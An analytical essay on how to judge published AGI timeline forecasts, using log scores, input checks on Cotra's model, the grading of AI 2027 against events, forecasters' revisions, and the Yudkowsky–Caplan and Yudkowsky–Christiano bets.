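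Forecasters sometimes fear that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website. People who saw a statement of uncertainty regarded the figure as less certain, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This favours publishing a range. However, all three studies concerned climate, weather or present-day facts. A forecast of AGI is much stranger, and a reader who understands the range may still doubt that anyone could know it.

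Experts' answers also depend on how the question is worded. The AI Futures Project mentions a 2023 survey of AI academics in which results differed greatly between respondents asked for the probability of a milestone by a certain year and those asked for the year by which it would reach a certain probability. The median for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. If a newspaper quotes only one of these dates, readers can't tell how much the wording affected it.

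### Authority from a long report

Yudkowsky fears that elaborate forecasts persuade people for the wrong reason. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, his imaginary Moravec defends the date of 2010 by describing the work behind it, with several chapters on whether computers will keep getting faster and another on the retina. Readers rightly impressed by the chapters on computers may trust the date as well, although it also depends on how much computing power AGI needs, which Moravec could only guess.

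Alternative calculations can increase this unearned authority. Suppose a single calculation typically misses the date of AGI by ten years. If five such calculations made independent errors, their average would typically miss by only

10 / √5 ≈ 4.5 years.

But calculations in the same report often share an assumption, such as how the brain compares with a computer. Suppose that this shared assumption causes a typical error of eight years and that the remaining error in each calculation is six, which together make ten. The average of five then misses by

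√(8² + 6²/5) ≈ 8.4 years.

Adding a hundred more calculations would not bring the error below eight. A reader who sees five answers close together may think the forecast is twice as accurate as it is.

The usual reply is that a long report also shows readers where to look for weak assumptions. The AI Futures Project argues that its model makes explicit a judgement its members would otherwise make in their heads. The project tells readers that only some inputs come from data and the rest are guesses, which they can replace with their own.

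Critics found mistakes in the model published with *AI 2027*. Lifland told AXRP that a reader named Peter Johnson noticed problems first, and that a critic writing as titotal later made good points that led the team to adjust the model. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms but rejected titotal's argument that this kind of modelling has little value. By July 2025, three months after publication, he had moved his median date for AGI later by two years. He attributed the change to the corrections and to evidence that AI had slowed some programmers down.

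This took much less time than the five years before anyone corrected the algorithmic progress figure in Cotra's report. But most people who gave the first forecast too much weight didn't read the correction. Publishing assumptions helps the few who check them, while the press and most readers see a date with a model behind it. The confusion over Lifland's settings shows that even a label right beside the graph helps little. Yudkowsky is therefore right about how authority spreads, though publishing the same date without the calculations would give the few critics less to check.

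### Whether early dates speed up a race

An older worry is that people who hear that AGI is close will hurry to build it first. Gary Marcus raises a version of this worry in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He regards scenarios like *AI 2027* as marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic, which need investors to believe that AGI is imminent. He argues that such scenarios distract people from the flaws in the companies' claims and give more power to the companies racing hardest. He also says that many of the talking points in *AI 2027* have resurfaced in Washington. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), US vice president JD Vance has read it.

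The worry has a historical precedent. Szilard's warning to the United States in 1939 gave no date for the bomb. In 1941, Britain's MAUD committee reported that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, and its report helped greatly to turn a modest American effort into a full-scale programme. The date was too early, and Germany, the feared rival, never came close to a bomb. However, the report was secret and went to governments already at war or preparing for it, whereas a public forecast also reaches people who want to slow development.

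The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open, and spreading power among more companies and countries. *AI 2027* warns against racing by having everyone die in the ending where the leading company does not slow down. But the company hesitates to slow down because China is only a few months behind, and an official who remembers that part could conclude that the United States should go faster. Lifland believes that some people have started working on AI safety because of the scenario.

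AI companies probably didn't learn from outside forecasters that AGI might be close. In 2025 the AI Futures Project noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already giving dates such as 2027 and 2028, which were earlier than most experts'. An independent forecast could still help the companies by persuading investors and ministers who distrust their claims. Nobody has measured that effect, and the fact that a vice president read a scenario doesn't show what he would have done without it.

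If the worry is justified, declining to name a year does little to address it. A government racing a rival needs only to believe that AGI could come soon, and Yudkowsky's advice to expect at most two years of warning gives it a reason to believe that, even without a median date.

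## How published timelines are scored before AGI arrives

An AGI date that reaches investors and a vice president should be tested. AGI's arrival would test it, but too late to help anyone decide whether to believe the forecast. Until then, readers can count the years that pass without AGI, check how well the forecaster predicted the trends behind the date, and look at how the forecast has changed.

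### What an uneventful year costs

The log score can be applied to a timeline forecast before AGI arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives probability p to AGI arriving by a certain date. Her penalty is −log₂(1 − p) bits if the date passes without AGI and −log₂(p) bits if AGI arrives in time.

Cotra's report gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031. Under logarithmic scoring, her penalty will be −log₂(0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits if it hasn't arrived by then and −log₂(0.1) ≈ 3.3 bits if it has. Her median was 2052. If that year passes without transformative AI, the penalty will be one bit, as it would be for any median.

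Other forecasts have earlier deadlines. In February 2024, Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 50% chance within three years, which sets a deadline of February 2027. In September 2025, he gave it an 80–90% chance within a decade, according to Rodriguez's (2025) interview with him. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

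| Forecast | Probability | Cost if the date passes without it | Cost if it arrives in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, by 2031 | 10% | 0.15 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Alexander, by 2027 | 25% | 0.4 bits | 2 bits |
| Kokotajlo, by February 2027 | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Kokotajlo, by September 2035 | 80–90% | 2.3–3.3 bits | 0.15–0.3 bits |

A 50% forecast has a log loss of one bit whether or not the event happens, so the outcome in February 2027 can only be used to compare Kokotajlo's forecast with someone else's. Suppose a rival gave AGI a 10% chance over the same three years, and a reader trusted the two equally. If AGI doesn't arrive, the reader should put 64% of their trust in the rival and 36% in Kokotajlo, because the rival gave that outcome 90% and Kokotajlo gave it 50%. If AGI does arrive, Kokotajlo's share should rise to 83%. The absence of AGI by February would therefore be evidence against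 him, but much weaker evidence than the phrase "failed prediction" suggests.

Scores taken before AGI arrives also favor people who expect it late. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving over some period really is 50%. Someone who says 50% gets a penalty of one bit whether or not it arrives. Someone who says 10% gets a penalty of 0.15 bits if it doesn't arrive and 3.3 bits if it does, an average of 1.7. Someone who says AGI will never come gets no penalty until it does. The 50% forecast scores better than the 10% forecast on average, but the 10% forecast scores better whenever AGI doesn't arrive, and those are the only cases anyone can score while still waiting for it.

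### Agreeing on whether it has happened

These calculations assume that everyone will know whether AGI has arrived by the deadline. The LessWrong writer jessicata, who collects and marks dated AI predictions every year, warned in her review of 2025 that "AGI" is becoming a less useful term. She judged nine of the eleven predictions she marked for that year false or mostly false. Eight of the nine overestimated AI progress, though she noted that people who expect little progress are less likely to make striking predictions about the next few months.

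The easiest predictions to score included a test. The programmer Victor Taelin had expected AGI by the end of 2025 and defined it as an algorithm that could prove theorems as well as he could in a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs. No such algorithm appeared. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human was harder to score. jessicata called it "mostly false" because AI is far better than people at some things and worse at others.

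A prediction can include a number and still be hard to score. In 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. jessicata marked this false because she thought lines of code were the wrong measure, since a simple script can produce millions of useless ones. A reader objected that lines were the natural meaning of "90 percent of the code". They had to choose a definition themselves, code that large companies had adopted, before agreeing that Amodei had probably been wrong.

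Anthropic's prediction for early 2027 is also open to interpretation. It describes AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields. One of jessicata's readers took this to mean AI that can do tasks that take a laureate hours or days, not make discoveries that take years. Anthropic also gave no probability, so its prediction has no log score. Redwood Research wrote its own definition and gave the prediction a 6% chance on that basis, so its forecast can be scored. Its penalty will be about 0.09 bits if the prediction fails by that definition and about 4 bits if it comes true.

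Kokotajlo's February 2024 remark didn't define AGI. Three months earlier, he had given 2027 as his median for when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. The AI Futures Project's current standard, TED-AI, is stricter. If AI meets the first standard in early 2027 but not the second, each side could claim to have won. Kokotajlo, at 50%, would lose one bit under either definition, but his rival, at 10%, would lose 3.3 bits under the first and 0.15 under the second.

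### Checking what went into the date

Cotra's model needed estimates of how fast chips would get cheaper, budgets would grow and algorithms would improve, all of which people can measure before AGI arrives. In his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander checks these estimates using John Crox's 2025 report card, which compared the assumptions in Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model with Epoch AI's measurements. Davidson had added the possibility of AI speeding up its own development, but Alexander thinks most of the criticisms also apply to Cotra's version.

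The most important quantity is effective computation, the amount of computing used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

| | Expected yearly growth | Measured yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective computation | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra and Davidson were close to right about how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. They didn't account for companies training their models for longer, but about three quarters of the shortfall in their forecasts, measured in powers of ten, came from algorithms.

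A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Alexander says that the model had to cross about twelve powers of ten from GPT-3, which came out in 2020. Growth of 3.6 times a year is 0.56 powers of ten, and 10.7 times a year is 1.03, so the wait is

12 / 0.56 ≈ 21 years  or  12 / 1.03 ≈ 12 years,

which gives 2041 or 2032. The full models also let spending slow down and research speed up, but their answers are similar. Davidson's median was 2043, and Alexander reports that Crox's corrections moved it to 2030.

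Cotra based her figure for algorithms mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They found that by 2019 researchers could match a well-known 2012 image-recognition program with about 44 times less computation, a halving every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years because she thought researchers improve faster on narrow tests than they would on the whole problem of transformative AI. Later work suggested the opposite, that progress looks slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and fast on hard ones. Her adjustment caused less than a third of the error in this input, because even a halving every 16 months means efficiency grows only 1.7 times a year, far below the measured 3.0.

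Cotra had expected many readers to want to change this figure. The blogger nostalgebraist briefly quoted her admission that she had spent little time on it, in a critique arguing that the report depended mainly on computers continuing to get cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, came closer by predicting, with two more years of data than Cotra had, that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also said the model was overconfident because it used single values for its most important inputs. A range for algorithmic progress would have given more weight to early dates. Cotra's model put less than a 10% chance on AGI coming as early as the median forecast of 2026.

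Alexander goes a little too far in taking all this as good news for forecasting, on the grounds that correcting one or two inputs would have made the 2020 report look remarkably prescient. The measured growth rates moved Crox's starting date of 2040 only to late 2034. The rest of the shift, to around 2030, came from his estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure he admitted was hard to ground in evidence.

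Alexander also says the corrected date matches "the current vibes". He is comparing one forecast with others, many of which extrapolate the same measurements. Nobody has yet tested Cotra's assumption about how much computation AGI needs, and if AGI arrives in 2050, her original report will have been better than the corrected one. Moravec was right about the speed of supercomputers but missed the date because he was wrong about how much computation AI needs.

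A model can also receive a log score for its near-term predictions. The AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the group inferred from METR's report in November 2026. If the inference is right, the model's log penalty is at least 4.6 bits, more than Cotra's would be if transformative AI arrived by 2031.

### Grading *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* makes many predictions about events before AGI, though it has no single input for critics to correct. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025. For each measurable prediction, they estimated how fast events had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 meant on schedule and 0.5 meant half as fast. Their overall figure was about 0.65.

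The scenario expected AI to reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025. The best system scored 74.5%, up from 72% at the start, a rise about a fifth as large as expected. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the fifteen measurable predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. A simple average of all fifteen gives a pace of 0.75, and the median is 0.84. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and got between 0.58 and 0.66. This was reasonable because the main uncertainty about AGI is what a given amount of computing can achieve, but it made real events look slower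 compared with the scenario.

The length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time was harder to grade, because the same measurements gave two different results. It was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' 2025 model in which events went as fast as in *AI 2027*. But it was growing only 0.66 times as fast as the line on their published graph, which contained an error and showed a steeper line than that run.

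They then turned the overall pace into a date. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and has AI research taking off from January 2027, 21 months later. At 65% of the pace, that takes

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months,

until about December 2027, and superintelligence follows in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, they moved the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

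*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment written in autumn 2025, put events about a month behind the scenario. The scenario was then about six months old, so a month's delay implies that events were moving at roughly 0.83 times the predicted pace. The scenario's authors estimated 0.65, which implies a delay of about three months by the end of the year. Their harsher grade is some evidence that they weren't grading themselves generously, but some of the claims they had to grade were vague. They thought that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions had held up, and admitted that one passage about how companies train AI had been easy because it was already true when they published it. One reader asked how they could say that the leading company was at most two months ahead without naming the company.

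By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It had dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the SWE-bench miss, and some older ones about computing power. Dropping them makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but the new figure is a poor grade for the original scenario because it excludes one of the worst misses. The group also conceded that China had apparently not gathered its AI companies into one national effort, which the scenario had expected by then. The scenario's largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which hadn't risen in the survey the group had chosen to track.

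The grades don't yet clearly separate the scenario from its rivals. Matthew Barnett expected *AI 2027* to look roughly correct "based on vibes" until around 2029, in a prediction that jessicata collected. But he didn't expect the US economy to grow by more than 15% in any year before 2030. If he is right, the scenario will get good marks for several years and then fail on its most important claims. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a related reason for caution. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But two people can agree on the scores and still disagree on the date, because one considers benchmarks a much weaker guide to real work.

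### How two forecasters changed their minds

The AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI up to January 2026. I calculated the final row below from the group's April 2026 update, which reported that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (inferred later) | unknown |
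| Early 2020 | 2050 (inferred later) | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 (for a "point of no return") | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 (recalled later) | 2060 (recalled later) |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
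| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The group guessed Kokotajlo's first two medians from the chances he had given human-level AI by 2040, which were 30% and later 40%. If AGI had the same chance of arriving each year, the medians would be about 2061 and 2047, so the 2018 figure could easily be wrong by a decade. His median's drop from 2050 to 2030 in a single year may be partly due to a switch from forecasting AGI to forecasting a point of no return, which could come earlier.

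Lifland's 2060 figure is also uncertain, because it comes from his later remark that his views had been roughly the same as Karnofsky's, which were about transformative AI. Both series have much firmer records from 2022 onwards.

### Learning and drifting

A forecaster's median date can move later even if she hasn't changed her mind about anything, though many people treat a date that keeps moving later as a sign of a bad forecast. The invented forecaster's most likely year was 2028, and her median at the end of 2026 was late 2030. If 2027 passes without AGI, she removes the 10% she had given that year and scales up the rest, and her median becomes the end of 2031. If 2028 passes too, it becomes the end of 2034, four years later than her original median, even though she has learned only that AGI hasn't arrived yet.

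Kokotajlo's record probably includes some of this drift. Suppose the 50% he gave in February 2024 was spread evenly over the three years. By January 2026, about a third of his total probability was on dates that had passed without AGI. With no other news, his new median would be the date by which he had originally given AGI about a 67% chance of arriving. He had described the remaining half of his probability as declining for a while, then having a long tail, so that date could easily be around 2030. He may have changed his mind less than the move from 2027 to December 2030 suggests.

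Moves to earlier dates need a reason, because the passing of time doesn't explain them. A good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way her next revision will go, because if she could, she would revise now. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going the same way would have been one in sixteen. This suggests that his first date was too late and that he corrected it too slowly. He says that in 2021 he was allowing for a bias towards short timelines among people who work on AI, and he seems to have allowed too much.

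His reasons for the moves vary in quality. In July 2022 he moved from 2060 to 2050, writing that he had badly underestimated AI's progress on two tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge, which is a reason readers can check. He no longer remembers exactly why he moved to 2038, and he attributes the move to 2035 at least partly to spending time with people who had shorter timelines. They may have had good arguments, but a reader who counts him and them as independent forecasters would be counting the same opinion twice. Kokotajlo was similarly candid in February 2025, when he credited his move to 2028 mainly to an argument that Lifland and a colleague had developed, but suspected that it had convinced him because recent events had already shaped his intuitions.

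The April 2026 changes combined measurement and impression. Both men shortened their estimate of how long it takes for the length of coding task that AI can complete to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, after METR revised its measurements and tested new models. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of task he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete, from three years of human work to one, because a new model had impressed him. At a doubling every four months, this saves

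4 × log₂(3) ≈ 6 months,

which is about a third of the year and a half by which his date for an Automated Coder moved.

A forecast can also change without any news. In the comments on that update by the AI Futures Project, another forecaster placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then thought more carefully and decided he was close to Lifland. He admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". In such cases, readers can learn almost nothing from a shift of a few months.

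The old joke that strong AI is always thirty years away describes an empty kind of revision, in which the date moves a year later every year. The log score penalizes this habit. If a forecaster always keeps her median M years ahead and gives AGI the same chance in each coming year, she loses 1/M bits for every year without AGI. A forecaster who always says "three years" loses a bit every three years and soon has a bad record, while one who always says "thirty years" takes thirty years to lose a bit and could keep it up for a whole career.

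The same rule gives a rough score for the two real forecasters. Their medians at the start of 2023, 2024 and 2025 imply a total penalty of about 0.9 bits for Kokotajlo and 0.24 for Lifland, which means that three years without AGI were about 1.6 times as likely under Lifland's forecasts. This probably exaggerates the difference, because Kokotajlo would have given 2023 less than an equal share of the probability. But the score counts each forecast for as long as it stood. A reader who looks only at someone's latest date may never see a missed deadline, because the forecaster can always revise the date just before it passes.

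Revisions don't have to bring forecasters closer together or make them more certain. One of the AI Futures Project's modelers said another year of data should, on average, narrow the forecast range for an Automated Coder. But if AGI began to look further away, the range could widen, because the probability would spread over more of the later years. In August 2026 a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians weren't getting closer together, even though AGI was supposedly near. Lifland called this somewhat concerning. Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model and most of their evidence, so the gap of about four years between their medians must come largely from judgements that the evidence hasn't settled.

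### Hindsight in both directions

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a past forecast as if the outcome had been foreseeable. Critics show it when they quote a forecast's year and leave out its probability, as several newspapers did with 2027. Careful graders make the same mistake. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during 2025, and jessicata marked this as false. A fairer score is −log₂(0.4) ≈ 1.3 bits, slightly worse than the 1 bit a 50% forecast would get. It was probably a bad forecast, but one outcome isn't enough to show that, because a well-calibrated forecaster's 60% predictions should fail about 40% of the time.

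Yudkowsky thinks forecasters can use probabilities to protect themselves from being clearly proven wrong. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he credits his younger self, who had named 2020 outright, with being "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed". His younger self could instead have used the same bad reasoning to reach the same date, then put a dignified, wide distribution around it.

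A forecaster who spreads probability over more years loses less when a date passes without AGI. Suppose two forecasters in 1999 both had a median of 2020, but one gave AGI a 90% chance by 2025 and the other gave it 55%. When 2025 ended without AGI, the first had lost 3.3 bits under a logarithmic score and the second only about 1.2. If both had used the same worthless method, the second could keep using it for decades with little embarrassment. But a forecaster who is that uncertain would be lying if she narrowed her range to make her forecast easier to refute. She can instead add predictions about the next year or two, as *AI 2027* did, so that readers can score those sooner.

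Supporters of dated forecasts also use hindsight when they single out the forecasters who now look good. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that around 2000 both Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, predicted AGI in the late 2020s. In 2025 Legg still gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within three years. Moravec, who had used much the same method, had moved his date from 2010 to 2040 by 1999. Kurzweil and Legg look better today because many other people now expect AGI around the dates they chose, though AGI hasn't arrived yet.

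Alexander introduced *AI 2027*, which he helped to write, by praising a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo had described the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten lists some of its errors. The essay predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The essay therefore gives no sign that Kokotajlo habitually expects things too soon. Its record is good, but Alexander chose it after seeing how it turned out. A fairer test would choose the forecasters first and score all of them afterward.

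Forecasters can guard against both kinds of hindsight by saying in advance what they will check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo listed several figures that *AI 2027* implied for the end of the year. The leading company would have $55 billion in annual revenue, a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and AI that speeds up its software research by 1.9 times. They warned that even these results probably wouldn't justify high confidence about whether AI research would take off in 2027.

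## Whether declining to give a date protects a view from being scored

Lifland and Kokotajlo have told readers which figures to check at the end of 2026. Yudkowsky has published no such list, but he named years freely when he was young and has since made bets and technical claims that other people can check.

### The dates he gave when he was young

In 1999 Yudkowsky estimated that self-improving AI would arrive in 2020, and he also forecast "nanowar, before 2015", meaning a war fought with molecule-sized machines. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel collected other early forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). In 2001 Yudkowsky's small team was trying to build the AI itself, and he expected it to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The team added that the date was only a guess and depended heavily on funding.

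Yudkowsky later explained that he had started from his real guess, 2008 to 2015, and moved both ends of the range outward until an arrival outside them seemed unlikely. When the writer Kevin Kelly collected predictions of the Singularity, he recorded only the early end of the range, much as newspapers later reduced *AI 2027* to a single year.

A range with no probability attached has no exact log score, but a reader can bound the score by assuming a probability. One of Yudkowsky's defenders thought his range, which ended in 2020, sounded like a 70% interval. If so, he had left at most 30% for later dates and lost at least 1.7 bits when AGI didn't arrive by the end of 2020. If he meant 90%, he lost at least 3.3 bits. Someone who in 2001 had given AGI a 20% chance by 2020 lost only 0.3 bits.

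He also owned a T-shirt with "Singularity 2005" spray-painted on it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he describes the date as an aim, because people were dying for lack of superintelligence and he wanted to finish before Moravec's date of 2010. Nobody can score an aim as wrong the way they can a forecast, although someone who aims to finish in six years presumably thinks there is some chance of doing so.

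He includes himself among the people for whom forecasting AGI from biology didn't work. But he also thinks his nineteen-year-old self was "not completely foolish", because Moravec's calculation was irrelevant and, for all anyone knew, six years of hard work might have been enough. The correct answer, he says, was "I don't know". Not knowing is a reason not to rule out 2005, but it doesn't support calling 2020 the most realistic estimate.

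Yudkowsky also excuses the missing probabilities by saying that almost nobody in 1999 attached them to forecasts. Readers objected that the economist Robin Hanson had been writing about betting on scientific theories since 1990. In his own essay, Yudkowsky praises another counterexample, Vinge's 1993 statement about which dates would surprise him.

One reader suspected that Yudkowsky later avoided specific dates because of these early misses. Yudkowsky gives other reasons, and he objects to people who get something wrong and then argue that nobody else could do better.

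### Garfinkel's case against deferring to him

In the spring of 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to die from misaligned AI. Garfinkel worried that many people were adopting this view because Yudkowsky held it. He argued that they should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time, and he gave examples of Yudkowsky's predictions that he considered dramatic and overconfident.

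Garfinkel called two of the examples fairly clear-cut. One was the 2001 forecast about the team's own AI. The other was Yudkowsky's guess, held until at least 1999, that world-destroying nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". Garfinkel understood this fear to be a large part of why Yudkowsky's institute, now MIRI, existed.

Garfinkel called three others somewhat disputable. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had imagined a small team in a basement writing an AI that would rewrite its own code and take off, with little computing power and little warning. Yudkowsky thought it at least plausible that economic output could then grow by twenty powers of ten in little more than a week. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had treated the early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they had large gaps, and had relied too heavily on theorems about rational choice.

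Both clear-cut examples include a year, and none of the disputable ones do. Fourteen years after the debate with Hanson, people were still arguing about who had won. Garfinkel thought the importance of data and computing power had favoured Hanson, while a defender replied that Yudkowsky's view was approximately correct and that he still held it. Nobody made a comparable defence of the prediction that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. Dropping dates did protect Yudkowsky in the sense that his later views are much harder to mark wrong.

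Garfinkel admitted that his sample was biased, heading the list "some cherry-picked examples" and writing that a fuller review "would surely give a more positive impression". He thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. He afterwards explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record, and used the first examples that came to mind. He conceded that he had not adequately supported his conclusion about how much to defer, but stood by his claim that the record shows a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

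A list of failures is not enough to support that claim. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster makes twenty predictions, each with 80% confidence. About four will fail, and a critic who publishes only those four can make her look reckless. Readers also need to see the sixteen that came true to tell her from an overconfident forecaster. Garfinkel's list does show that the record is mixed, since a few bad misses are enough to show that.

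The angriest reply compared the 1999 forecasts to a high-school essay. Yudkowsky tells visitors to his website to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Another commenter answered that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from the record, although someone who has visibly learned from a mistake is less likely to repeat it. Garfinkel rejected the comparison with schoolwork because few twenty-year-olds decide that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then devote years of their career to stopping it. He also thought the forecasts obviously resembled what Yudkowsky believes now.

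He had gone further and written that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these misses into account. This was too strong. Six months earlier, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* had admitted the error in the 1999 forecast, though so obliquely that a reader could miss it. Yudkowsky also wrote there that in the debate with Hanson he had meant his claims about how well AI would generalise as lower bounds. He thought he had half forgotten this himself, judging by how he felt when AlphaGo and GPT-3 appeared.

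A researcher who agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident offered a more useful defence. He argued that thinkers without embarrassing predictions have mostly avoided big claims, so a mixed record is to be expected from anyone who makes them. This is a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments but a weaker reason to adopt his probabilities, a distinction Garfinkel wanted to keep. By the same reasoning, if a clean record often belongs to someone who has predicted very little, readers shouldn't trust a person more because he has stopped giving dates and so stopped missing them.

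### The bet with Caplan

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers Yudkowsky's fears fanciful, paid him $100. Under the terms published in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2017), Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless misaligned AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world had ended. Under the same terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth.

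On the simplest reading, Yudkowsky gains $100 if the world ends and loses $100 if it doesn't, so the bet is fair to him if the probability of the world ending is 50%. Anyone who believed that probability would also have a median date for AGI before 2030, assuming that only AGI could end the world in this way. The bet therefore seems to reveal the number he declines to give.

It reveals much less, because he has had the money since 2017. Turning $100 into $200 over thirteen years takes a return of

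2^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 5.5% a year

above inflation. The bet is therefore a loan at 5.5% that Yudkowsky never repays if the world ends. As readers of Caplan's post noticed, he wouldn't repay a bank in that case either. Someone who can borrow only at 10% above inflation should accept Caplan's terms even if he is certain that the world will survive. Someone who can borrow at 3% should go to the bank, even if he is certain that it won't. Neither choice depends on the probability, so nobody can work out Yudkowsky's odds from his having accepted.

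In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander was right to treat the even odds in Yudkowsky's extinction bet with Caplan as less than fully serious. If humans are still here in 2030, a reader who takes those odds at face value can penalize Yudkowsky one bit, but no outcome can earn him credit. One commenter supposed that the world ends in 55% of possible futures and noted that Caplan would gain prestige in the other 45%, and Yudkowsky in none. Any score kept while waiting for AGI has a milder form of the same defect, since the side that expects the disaster can only lose points in the meantime.

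### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

A disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano produced a much better test. In 2021 they were arguing about how suddenly AI would improve, and they looked for a question on which their views gave different odds. They chose whether AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in early 2022. He put the chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold under the usual time limits at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%.

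Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had thought very carefully about his figure. Christiano had started below 4% and moved up after looking at problems and the scores needed for a medal. Yudkowsky said he would have to think more before he was confident how far above 16% to go. They were betting reputation, and Christiano offered one bit of credit if he lost, which is also what the log score gives.

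| Outcome | Christiano at 8% | Yudkowsky at 16% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold | 3.6 bits | 2.6 bits | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| AI does not | 0.12 bits | 0.25 bits | 0.13 bits to Christiano |

The stakes are lopsided because both men thought the event unlikely. A commenter on Christiano's post worked through an example with play money. If each man starts with 1,000 units, Christiano has to stake 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. Yudkowsky ends up with twice as much as Christiano if he wins, and Christiano ends up with 8% more than Yudkowsky if he doesn't.

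AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky won. A reader who had trusted him and his opponent equally should now trust him twice as much as his opponent on questions of this kind. Yudkowsky gave the event at least 16%, so he lost at most 2.6 bits. The superforecasters who gave it 2.3% lost 5.4 bits.

The question's wording mattered even here. The IMO Grand Challenge, the contest that inspired the question, required developers to release their AI as open source before the first day. Yudkowsky objected that such a rule could make the prediction fail even if the technical ability existed, and he stood by his figure only for the ability existing by the end of 2025. The companies whose systems reached gold had not released them this way, so he would have lost under the original rule. Christiano, commenting on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International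 Math Olympiad*, noted that people were also confusing "by the end of 2025" with "before the 2025 contest". He preferred the second as more precise. A result in July satisfied both.

The exam was also unusually favorable to AI systems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that an Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but this one had a single, exceptionally hard one. The AI systems failed it and solved the rest, which one coach rated easy to medium. Epoch AI regards this as a gain in reliability more than a new ability. Some of Yudkowsky's one bit of credit is therefore luck, although Christiano's forecast covered four contests and should have allowed for a favorable exam in one of them.

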